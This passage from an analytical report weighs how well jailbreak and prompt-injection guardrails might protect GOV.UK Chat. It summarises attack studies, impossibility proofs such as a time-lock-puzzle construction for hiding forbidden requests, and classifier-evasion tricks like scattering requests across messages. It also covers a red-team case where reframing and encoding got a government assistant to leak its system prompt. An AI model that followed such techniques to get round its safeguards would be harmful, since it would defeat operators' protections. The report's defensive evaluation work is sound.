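Later studies have also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the gap is often smaller. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average success rate against a set of defences on one small model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports rises of 8 to 40 percentage points when the attacker could try again. On one of the two models tested, most of the rise remained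 even when the attacker never saw the responses, so an operator can't expect much protection from hiding them. In the same study, a defence that checked both input and output did best on both models without refusing more often, which gives some support to GDS's approach.

The strongest recent models do much better than the 12 defences did, but they still fail sometimes. In tests described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Gemini 4 Argon. The share of attacks it resisted fell from 87% when the attacker could send up to 150 queries to 66% when the attacker had the largest budget in the study. Claude Opus 5, with its extra protections on, had a perfect score in 129 browser scenarios, but its true failure rate against that same attacker could still be about 2%.

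### What the mathematics rules out

Experiments can show that particular defences fail, but not that every possible defence must fail. Several groups have tried to prove more general results. Each theorem is correct under its assumptions, but a public-service chatbot may not meet them.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a perfect filter as one that reads a model's output, blocks it if it is forbidden and passes it if it is permitted, without ever making a mistake. If the model can produce every possible finite text, such a filter exists only when the rule defining forbidden output is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine in finite time whether a given text breaks the rule.

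A perfect filter would be a program that can always decide whether a text breaks the rule, so if no such program can exist, neither can the filter. A program can enforce a ban on a list of phrases by searching for them. But to enforce a ban on all computer code that would ever take a harmful action, the filter would have to predict what any piece of code will eventually do, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed in the 1930s that no program can do that for every case.

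The theorem doesn't apply to GOV.UK Chat because Chat's answers have a maximum length. There are only finitely many possible answers, so a perfect filter could in principle check each answer against a list of forbidden ones, though nobody could write that list in practice. Still, the theorem doesn't show that a good filter for Chat is impossible, and Amer and colleagues note that it gives no minimum error rate.

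Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, deal with the cost of computation. They ask whether a filter that runs much faster than the main model can always spot a harmful prompt. Their answer is no, and it relies on a device from cryptography called a time-lock puzzle. A typical puzzle takes a number *r* and asks for the result of squaring it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n* at each step:

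*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Whoever made the puzzle knows the two prime numbers that multiply to give *n*, and can use them as a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. The argument then goes as follows:

1. An attacker locks a forbidden request inside a puzzle that takes *t* steps to solve.
2. The locked request looks like random digits. Any program that writes text makes random choices between words, so the attacker can let those digits make the choices and produce an innocent-looking prompt.
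3. The main model has time to recover the digits, solve the puzzle and carry out the request.
4. The filter doesn't have that much time, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

The third step is the weak point, because Ball and colleagues had to construct a model that looks for such puzzles and obeys what it finds, and they admit that this behaviour is contrived. They have proved that some models can't be protected by a faster prompt filter, but they haven't proved this for Claude or any other particular model. They argue that apparently artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The results from Fairoze and colleagues partly support that argument, since they found a much simpler version of the same weakness in unmodified chatbots.

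Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, including filters that run for longer than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise, such as in a complicated business plan that hides a damaging consequence. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Many of GDS's worries are closer to the easy end. For example, a filter can usually spot a limerick, though a subtly wrong statement about someone's entitlement to a benefit is much harder to detect.

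Some filters rewrite a suspicious message before passing it on. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove with computer-checked mathematics that no rewriting filter can have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, meaning that similar messages get similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe messages unchanged.
- It makes every result safe.

To see why, imagine that every message has a danger score that changes smoothly from one message to the next, and that messages scoring below 10 are safe. The filter leaves messages scoring 9.9, 9.99 and 9.999 alone. Because it treats similar messages similarly, it must also leave alone the message they are approaching, which scores exactly 10 and so isn't safe.

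The basic result shows only that borderline messages like this one get through. Bhatt and colleagues can show that clearly unsafe messages also get through, but only if the danger score rises faster than the filter can bring it down. They also list cases the theorem doesn't cover, including filters that block messages, output filters and changes to the model's training. GOV.UK Chat's jailbreak check returns pass or fail, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

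Pant, Lohani and Kumar go back to the single stream of text. They ask how well anyone could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking only at how the model represents them internally. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With a TV of 0.98, even the best possible test would be wrong 1% of the time. At the level of single words there is bound to be some overlap, because "the" has the same code in GDS's instructions as in a user's message. Deeper in the model, where the representations also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume that an overlap remains and don't prove it.

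From this and a further argument about training, they conclude that if a model processes everything together, no one can guarantee that changes in wording or encoding alone will never affect its decisions. No finite amount of training can check every possible wording. This is a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises perfection, but it doesn't show that an attack on any particular model will succeed.

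### Why a bypass that exists may still be hard to find

A proof that a bypass exists does not show how much work it takes to find one. Every encrypted bank transaction has a key that would unlock it, and an attacker could in theory guess that key. Banks rely on encryption anyway because guessing would take too long to be practical. A guardrail could likewise be good enough if finding a bypass took too much work.

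Estimates of how hard encryption is to break rest on decades of evidence, and guardrails have nothing similar. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the way encryption is if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. People working by hand also broke many of the defences the team tested.

Good design seems able to make guardrails harder to bypass. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) examines a defence that monitors a model's internal activity for two warning signals and blocks a message only when both are strong. JBShield's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 0% of the time in some settings. Derya and Sunar suppressed one of the signals, and their attacks succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. They then built a replacement that checks for inconsistencies across several layers of the model. An attacker has to weaken the model's tendency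 to refuse while making its internal activity look normal, and those two goals conflict. Their best attack on the new defence succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing. This is encouraging, but they were testing their own defence, and JBShield also looked strong before other researchers attacked it.

Average error rates can also mislead when some users are trying to cause errors. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of ordinary use, there is a filter that never passes a forbidden answer and wrongly blocks as few permitted ones as you like. It works by passing only the answers on a very long approved list. For attackers they give a different calculation, in which the expected loss per use is at least

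α × σ × λ

where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker succeeds and λ is the least that a success costs. In GDS's pilots about one question in 52 was a jailbreak attempt. If 1% of attempts worked, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be one successful jailbreak for every 5,200 questions. The service could be excellent for everyone else and that number wouldn't change. A better guardrail lowers σ, which is why the UK AI Security Institute's records of how long its experts need to break a system are more useful to an operator than another proof that it can be broken.

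### What would settle the question

Some narrow rules can be made impossible to bypass. A program can block every message that contains sixteen digits in a row, however the message is worded. A chatbot that could only choose between replies written in advance by officials could not be manipulated into writing anything else, though it would be far less useful than GOV.UK Chat and could still choose the wrong reply. Simple checks can also protect specific pieces of information. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* compared nine set-ups, and every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail used ordinary application code to check the model's answers, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the test involved known secrets, and most of what a government wants to prevent is harder to define.

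For open-ended conversation, a guarantee would probably need a different kind of model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes several ideas that researchers are exploring, such as blocks of text that a model can read but can't follow as instructions. Pant and colleagues exempt such designs from their theorem, along with systems in which separate software decides what the model may do. They also note that computer engineers faced a similar problem with buffer overflows, in which a computer runs an attacker's data as program code. Containing those took about three decades and many partial measures.

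Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would do little to prevent jailbreaks, because a chatbot is supposed to treat its user's message as a request. Confirming that the words came from the user wouldn't settle whether a verse about council tax is a harmless way of explaining it or a breach of GDS's rules. Someone would still have to define the rule, and the model or a filter would have to apply it to wordings nobody had anticipated.

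Without a guarantee, an operator has to depend on tests. A test can show at most that capable people tried hard to break a defence and failed, not that the defence is unbreakable. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found that jailbreak results depend on what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get and who judges the answers. They want researchers to set the number of attempts before testing starts. The choice of judge can matter just as much. Niloy and Rahaman measured an attack success rate of 40.8% for one model using a simple rule-based judge, but 18.4% when a language model judged the same responses.

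*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a demanding test for defences that control what an agent does. The attacker knows the defence's rules and adapts to them across 629 security cases, and the test also measures how much useful work the agent can still do. If attacks almost never succeeded in this test, that would be good evidence that the newer defences are better than those that Nasr and colleagues broke.

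A similar test would suit GOV.UK Chat. Testers would know how its filters work and have a fixed number of attempts at each forbidden request, and people would check the results. GDS would also need to count how many ordinary questions the filters block, because it could otherwise improve its score by refusing more of them. Amer and colleagues would have policymakers write rules in the same terms, replacing a demand that a chatbot "never" do something with an error rate they would tolerate for a stated use and kind of attacker.

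## How much effort a bypass takes, and what raises it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures guardrails by how long its experts take to get past them. By this measure, some guardrails have become much stronger since 2024, though the experts have broken every system they tested. Companies put most of their guardrail work into preventing a few severe dangers, above all help with making biological weapons. The Government Digital Service (GDS) is concerned about different risks, so it may not get the same protection from the models it uses.

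### Ten minutes and seven hours

In these tests, AISI's staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, often working with the company that built the system. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. Against the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a technique that was already public. Against the newer one, the work took more than seven hours and required a new technique. The two attacks got the models to comply about equally often, but the second took roughly 40 times as long.

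This is real progress, but the comparison covers two unnamed systems, with one time for each, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI measured whether the model complied, which doesn't show that its answers were accurate or that a beginner could use them. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop such an attack, but copying one can be much faster. The expert who took 10 minutes used an attack that someone else had already developed and published.

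In a talk the same month, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that one model took about 5 hours to break for requests about biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Their users can remove the refusal training and switch off any filters, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric", and the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

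More capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks in a public competition, run with the security firm Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents. AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much work a company put into them. GDS therefore can't count a switch to a more capable model as a security improvement until it has tested the new one.

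Attackers improve too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Failed attempts take time and can also expose the attacker. AISI spent the summer of 2025 attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and reported more than a dozen weaknesses, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Towards the end, developing a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding. OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI's testers and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models, so an outsider would have had a harder time. GOV.UK Chat users have to sign in, so GDS could also act against someone who keeps trying, if its monitoring detects the failed attempts.

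### Classifiers trained from written rules

AISI attributes the progress partly to extra layers of monitoring, and gives Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as an example. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask for. A language model writes example questions and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. Software then translates and rewords the examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to some of them. The researchers train one classifier on the questions to check what users send, and another on the answers to check what the model writes.

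Researchers testing a prototype offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively participated, for an estimated 4,720 hours, a figure based partly on participants' own reports. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody managed all ten. When the researchers replayed a sample of the contestants' prompts, 14% succeeded against a model that had only its refusal training. An input classifier reduced that to 2%, and an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

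The contest set a demanding standard for attackers because someone planning a weapon needs many detailed and correct answers, whereas someone who wants to embarrass a government needs only a screenshot of one bad answer. Contestants got single answers fairly often. More than 30 of their reports contained a successful answer to the easiest question, and four contained one to the hardest. Sharma and colleagues doubt that many of these answers were very useful, since contestants had often reworded the question into something innocent or obtained very long answers that happened to score well. Even so, a system with no universal jailbreak can still regularly give single bad answers.

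The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. A later version used smaller models and many more harmless examples. It refused an extra 0.38% of traffic and raised computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests that included new kinds of jailbreak, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to below 5%, but this version was not tested in a contest.

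Attackers then found two ways round classifiers of this kind. They could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces across a long message, or have the model answer in terms that looked innocent to a filter that checked only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a classifier that checks the answer together with the question. To save money, they put a much cheaper probe in front of it. The probe uses calculations the main model has already made while writing, and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

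Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the finished system. They found one serious weakness, defined as a technique that worked on more than five of the eight target questions, and it took 30 hours. The previous generation had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The new system's rate per attempt was just over a quarter of the old one, but a single weakness is very little evidence. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The saving in computing is much more certain, with the new classifiers using 3.5% as much extra computing as the old ones. Outside experts with automated tools had also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, after substantial effort.

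Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two scattering attacks on Claude Opus 4 and saw its GPQA score fall from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Such a drop matters a great deal to someone who needs correct laboratory instructions, but hardly at all to someone who wants a chatbot to insult a minister.

### The safety margin

A classifier's operator has to choose how suspicious a message must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic deliberately errs on the side of blocking, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its cybersecurity classifiers block requests that are clearly dangerous, requests that could be either attack or defence, and, as a safety margin, some requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless. A jailbreak that shifts the boundary slightly unblocks only requests in this margin, which are of little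 use to an attacker.

Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. That margin mattered in June 2026, when the company briefly withdrew Fable 5 after the US government learned of a bypass. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work and classed the bypass as minor, reaching only borderline requests. It then trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

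A wide margin around a forbidden subject blocks fewer legitimate questions when few people have an honest reason to go near it. AISI similarly notes that misuse may be easier to defend against when few harmless requests resemble it. This is a problem for government services, because people ask about benefit fraud when they think they have been overpaid, and about immigration offences when a visa has expired. A margin around "advice on anything illegal" would block many of them.

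The harm from a wrong block also depends on what the user gets instead. When a classifier stops a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. GDS could offer blocked users ordinary GOV.UK search results, which is roughly what they had before GOV.UK Chat existed.

### Training against an automated attacker

Classifiers leave the main model as it was. OpenAI has also tried to make the model itself harder to manipulate, by training it against another model whose only job is to attack. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, published their account of this in July. They set up the training as a contest:

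1. The attacker, GPT-Red, receives a goal, such as making an agent leak private data, and one place where it may insert text, such as a search result.
2. It tries drafts on the defending model, sees what happens and revises them before submitting a final version.
3. It earns a reward if the attack works and stays within the rules.
4. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and for completing its original task, so it can't win by refusing everything.

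GPT-Red, the attacking model, and the model it attacks both learn from the result, so each has to improve as the other does. GPT-Red trained against several different defenders at once, because with only one it tended to use only a narrow set of attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent main models.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time in a test modelled on an earlier public competition. The test's goals and settings were unlike those in training. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, a form of the confusion that Ye and colleagues studied, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. GPT-5.6 did less well on the strongest attacks and on types of task that OpenAI had kept out of its training,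 resisting between about 50% and 89%. Scoring errors may account for some of those failures.

Most of these tests used attacks from GPT-Red, which was also used in training, so they reveal less about attackers who use different methods. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the earlier competition, but those attacks were fixed in advance and aimed at older models. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in a similar kind of test. The most important gap for a public chatbot is that GPT-Red has so far had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content and on attacks spread over several messages, as Wallace and colleagues point out.

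### Figures for current models

OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The table shows its results alongside recent ones for Claude and Gemini. Most of the Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but the hacking figure comes from OpenAI's separate account of the work that led to Astra. The Decoder reported the Claude results, and the Gemini result comes from the study of attacks by agent swarms.

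| Model | Attack | Share resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Instructions planted in outside text by an automated attacker | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attempts to override the operator's or developer's instructions | 99.99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks seeking forbidden help with hacking | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Instructions planted in web pages, without extra protections | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Instructions planted in web pages, with extra protections | 100% of 129 scenarios |
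| Gemini 4 Argon | Planted instructions, from an attacker with the study's largest budget | 66% |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the attackers were so different. Gemini's 66% was the best result in a study designed to put models under heavy pressure. On the same hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Some of OpenAI's jailbreak tests used attacks built to defeat its earlier models, which makes the older model look worse than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI also ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the public service, so Astra should be harder to jailbreak in ChatGPT than in the tests.

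A newer model can also be weaker in some respects. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a clearer example. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's November model before its release. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading screening, although GPT-6 Astra had behaved better at the same stage. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Variants with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, which is good evidence for having more than one layer of protection. GDS could see a similar lapse whenever it changes model.

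### The price in blocked questions

People asked about 26,000 questions in GDS's pilots, not counting jailbreak attempts. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of these would have stopped about 260 honest questions, or about one for every two jailbreak attempts. At the 0.38% rate that Sharma and colleagues measured, it would have stopped about 99. The newer system that Cunningham and colleagues built refused 0.05% of traffic, which would mean about 13 blocked questions here. That slightly overstates the number of honest questions blocked, because the 0.05% includes refusals of real attacks.

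GDS would probably not do as well. The Anthropic systems looked for a few subjects, such as nerve agents, that most users of a general chatbot never ask about. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter made more mistakes on harmless chemistry questions, which were close to the subject it was meant to block. On a government chatbot, sensitive and everyday subjects overlap much more. The mistakes would also fall mainly on people asking about subjects such as domestic abuse or a criminal record, who might trigger the filter repeatedly.

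The Government Digital Service reported in March 2026 that Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. About one in eight therefore went unanswered, and a good filter would add few more. It would be useful to know how many of those unanswered questions the guardrails blocked.

Making any one filter stricter blocks more honest messages, but a better filter can block fewer of them and also miss fewer attacks. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built refused 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.073% for the previous generation, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses in them. OpenAI also found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handled harmful ones more safely. A government that accepts a high rate of false positives as necessary for security may just have a poor filter.

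### Delay, and the trouble with streaming

GDS uses general models with written instructions as its filters. Sharma and colleagues compared this approach with classifiers they had trained for the task. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run. An advantage of written instructions is that GDS can change a rule by editing a sentence.

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues describe would add almost no delay. They estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But a probe has to read the main model's internal activity, and companies that sell access to closed models don't normally let customers do that. GDS gets Claude through Amazon's Bedrock platform, so it would probably need Anthropic or Amazon to supply the probe.

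Streaming, which shows an answer as the model writes it, would make the wait feel shorter without making the model faster. GDS invited 144 people to try four answer speeds and three ways of presenting a response, and participants liked streaming. But GDS's output filter needs the finished answer, so streaming would show users text before the filter had checked it. Deleting a bad answer from the screen won't help if the user has already read it or taken a screenshot.

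After every token, Anthropic's original output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Once the estimate passes a set level, the system cuts the answer off. This keeps most of a harmful answer from the user, who still receives whatever came before the cut. Small faults matter more with this design. During the contest, a set-up error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on that error.

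The method suits some of GDS's rules better than others. A filter can catch an insult or a phone number as it appears. But an answer about a benefit might mislead only because it leaves out an exception, and nobody can tell that until the answer ends. GDS could compromise by holding back each paragraph until a filter had checked it along with everything before it. The user would wait for the first paragraph instead of the whole answer, and a paragraph that broke a rule would never appear, but rules about the answer as a whole would still be hard to enforce.

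### Whether the protection carries over to a government service

Most of the strongest results here concern weapons and hacking, and there are good reasons to doubt that the same protection extends to what GDS wants to prevent.

Companies aim their classifiers at particular subjects. Anthropic, for example, has published a list of which harms Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are designed to prevent and which they aren't. A classifier trained on chemical weapons won't stop a chatbot from writing a limerick about a football club. The gap Davies found between biological misuse and other harmful requests shows how sharply protection can fall outside the chosen subjects, and many of GDS's concerns are milder still. On party politics, for instance, GDS has to rely entirely on its own instructions and filters.

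An operator's configuration can also change how well a model resists jailbreaks. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested three kinds of jailbreak on seven open models. They prepared each attack against a model with its default settings, then ran the same attack after adding an ordinary system prompt that gave the model a personality, such as being conscientious or outgoing. None of these prompts concerned safety. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the prompts raised the attack's success rate, in the most extreme case from 2% to 58%.

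Giving a model a personality could also lower the attack success rate, which fell from 54% to 2% for another model. No personality was consistently safe or unsafe. Prompts of the kind people share, which give a model a job or role, also changed one success rate by anywhere from a 10-point drop to a 50-point rise. Park and colleagues found that the system prompts moved the model's internal activity along a direction associated with refusing, and that its position along that direction strongly predicted whether an attack would work.

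The models were small and several years old, so the size of these swings is a poor guide to current ones. The basic finding is harder to dismiss, and a current model provides some support for it. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chatbot, the safety instructions in the chatbot's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. GDS wrote GOV.UK Chat's system prompt, so the service doesn't automatically benefit from Anthropic's instructions. AISI also warns that some ways of accessing a model leave out parts of its safeguards. GDS would need to confirm which of Anthropic's classifiers, if any, run on the version it gets through Bedrock.

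Some protection may still carry over. OpenAI trains its models to put the operator's instructions above the user's, whatever the subject, and GDS needs the same from Claude when a user tries to override its rules. But OpenAI trained and tested this partly with rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, which are much more definite than "avoid political rhetoric". The method behind Constitutional Classifiers could also transfer, because Sharma and colleagues built filters for different subjects by changing the constitution. GDS could write a constitution for its own rules that lists plenty of harmless questions about fraud and immigration as permitted, but it would then have to train and maintain its own model.

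AISI and the other outside testers judged GOV.UK Chat resilient overall, but that could describe a system that lasted ten minutes or one that lasted seven hours. To measure how much protection Chat inherits from its underlying model, the same testers would need to attack that model first as the developer supplies it and then inside GOV.UK Chat. In each setting, they would try requests about biological misuse and requests for a fixed list of outputs that GDS forbids, and record how long each bypass took.

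The times would show where the protection comes from. If biological requests took hours to get through on both the plain model and Chat, while requests on GDS's list took minutes, the model's stronger protection would not extend to government topics. If biological requests were easier to get through in Chat, GDS's configuration would be weakening the model's protection. If requests on GDS's list took minutes on the plain model but hours in Chat, GDS's guardrails would be providing the added protection.

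Testers should record both the time to a first bad answer, since one is enough for a screenshot, and the time to a technique that works on most of the list. Some testers should be ordinary users. The test need not be enormous. If 20 people each spent ten hours on Chat without success, the success rate would probably be no higher than one per 67 hours of work (the 95% upper limit, assuming a constant chance of success). That would rule out a weakness that people of similar skill could typically find in ten minutes. GDS would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or rewrote the system prompt, because either change could make the result invalid.

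## What attacks achieve against chatbots that hold only public information

An attacker who gets past GOV.UK Chat's guardrails still can't see anyone's records, because Chat searches only published guidance. The pilots give a rough idea of how often such an attack might work, but not of how much harm it would do. A useful comparison is the harm Chat can do by answering an honest question wrongly.

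### 508 attempts and no known success

The Government Digital Service (GDS) recorded 23,838 questions from 10,136 people in its web pilot and 2,670 from 641 people in its app pilot. It reported that its guardrails had blocked all 508 jailbreak attempts.

Even so, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.6%. To see where that ceiling comes from, suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and no attempt affects any other. The chance that all 508 fail is then

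(1 − *p*)^508

Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean run like this would happen only 5% of the time, and treat higher values as implausible. Here that limit is about 0.59%. A well-known shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of attempts, gives almost the same answer.

The table shows what three possible rates would mean in practice. The last column assumes that people keep trying to jailbreak Chat as often as they did in the pilots, about once every 52 questions.

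| True success rate | Chance of 508 failures in a row | Attempts needed for an even chance of success | Successes per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59% | 5% | 117 | 113 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 693 | 19 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 6,931 | 2 |

Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, so at the highest of these rates, a persistent attacker's 117 attempts would involve about 21 minutes of waiting. At the lowest rate, few people would have the patience to keep trying. GDS can't tell from the pilots which of the three is closest to the true rate.

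Even the ceiling of 0.59% is only indicative, because real attempts aren't independent. Someone whose first message fails will usually send a variation on it, and if one version works, the next probably will too. GDS published the number of attempts but not the number of people who made them. If 50 people made about ten attempts each, and each person's attempts tended to succeed or fail together, the pilots would amount to roughly 50 observations, and the ceiling would be about 6% of attackers. Most participants were probably not experts, since GDS had recruited them to try out a government service.

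The two pilots also tested different versions of Chat. GDS was using OpenAI's GPT-4o in mid-2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 by October 2025, so the web pilot probably ran on a different model from the app pilot. GDS didn't say how many of the 508 attempts were made in each pilot. If people tried equally often in both, only about 51 were in the app pilot, and 51 failures alone give a ceiling of about 6% on the success rate.

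A more basic problem is that GDS hasn't explained how it counted attempts. If it counted only the questions that failed Chat's jailbreak check, it had blocked every counted attempt by definition. Its monitoring may also have picked up other attempts.

GDS staff also read and scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers from the web pilot, about 4.5% of the total. If these were a random sample and none contained a jailbreak the filters had missed, then by the same arithmetic up to 0.28% of all the web pilot's questions, or about 66, could still have been undetected jailbreaks. GDS didn't say whether its reviewers were looking for them. In the app pilot, staff read more answers, but only those to questions within Chat's scope, which would leave out most jailbreak attempts.

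When Chat launched officially in May 2026, the Government Digital Service said it had performed as well on its first 15,000 public questions as in the recent pilot, but gave no new figures for jailbreaks. At the pilots' rate, those questions would have included nearly 290 more jailbreak attempts. Even if all of them failed, the ceiling on the success rate would drop only to about 0.4%, so counting more casual attempts builds confidence slowly.

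### What specialists found

Specialists know which attacks to try, so their failed attacks are better evidence of resilience than the same number of failed attacks by the public. Specialists have tested Chat twice, once at the AI Security Institute (AISI) and once in an IT Health Check, a standard security test for government systems, which the Government Digital Service completed in September 2025. Chat was resilient overall in both tests, but neither result is a guarantee.

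GDS has published these verdicts without the underlying results, such as how many attempts the testers made or whether any succeeded. The tests are a good reason to think Chat isn't easy to break, but they can't be combined with the 508 attempts to produce a better estimate.

SentinelOne's *Breaking the Black Box*, published in May 2026, gives a much fuller account of an attack on another government chatbot. SentinelOne is a security company that sells protection for AI systems. Its testers attacked an assistant that a government office runs to answer residents' questions about education. They started out knowing nothing about the assistant's instructions or design. They did not name the city or the assistant.

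The assistant withstood the usual attacks. It refused a direct order to abandon its instructions, a request presented as fiction and another presented as teaching material, and switching languages made no difference. SentinelOne thought it handled such attacks better than 80% of the chatbots it tests. The testers then disguised their requests as technical work and changed the form of the text, which combines reframing with encoding. This got them three things:

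- code for a web button, made to look like an alert, that linked to a fictitious site for stealing passwords
- an encoded version of a sentence falsely announcing that hackers had leaked all the student data
- what appeared to be a nearly word-for-word copy of the system prompt.

The first two are less impressive than they sound. The testers had supplied both the link and the false sentence, and the assistant returned them in a different form. The button could harm someone only if another website or program displayed it, and anyone able to arrange that could easily write the button too. The system prompt is a more serious loss, though the testers had no original to compare it with, and models sometimes invent system prompts. The text they obtained told the model to answer questions about its own workings as if talking to a child. The testers had already received an oddly childish reply to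 such a question, which suggests that the text was largely genuine.

When the testers asked for data about particular students, the assistant answered that it had none. SentinelOne credits the design, which limited the assistant to approved material. This must be right for student records, because a model can't reveal a record it has never received. SentinelOne applies the same reasoning to a request for a list of rude words, but this is doubtful because language models learn plenty of rude words in training. Restricting what a chatbot can look up protects private data but does little to control what it writes.

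This was one test of one system by SentinelOne, which has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses and didn't say how many attempts it needed. The test does show that a chatbot can stop every casual attack and still fail against someone who changes approach. GOV.UK Chat could have the same weakness even though it blocked all 508 attempts in the pilots.

### What an attacker gains

An attacker is most likely to get offensive or false text under an official name. The Government Digital Service lists inappropriate output under "reputational safety", one of six criteria it uses to evaluate Chat, and most of the damage does seem to be reputational. The attacker asked for the text and knows where it came from, so it can mislead people only if it reaches someone else.

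People usually see a jailbroken answer as a screenshot, but anyone with image-editing software can fake a screenshot of Chat insulting a minister. A real jailbreak is somewhat more credible, because other people may be able to repeat it and a journalist can watch it happen. GDS has some protection against fakes because it stores questions and answers for 12 months and can check whether an exchange took place. It could also publish the messages that led up to a bad answer, if privacy rules allowed.

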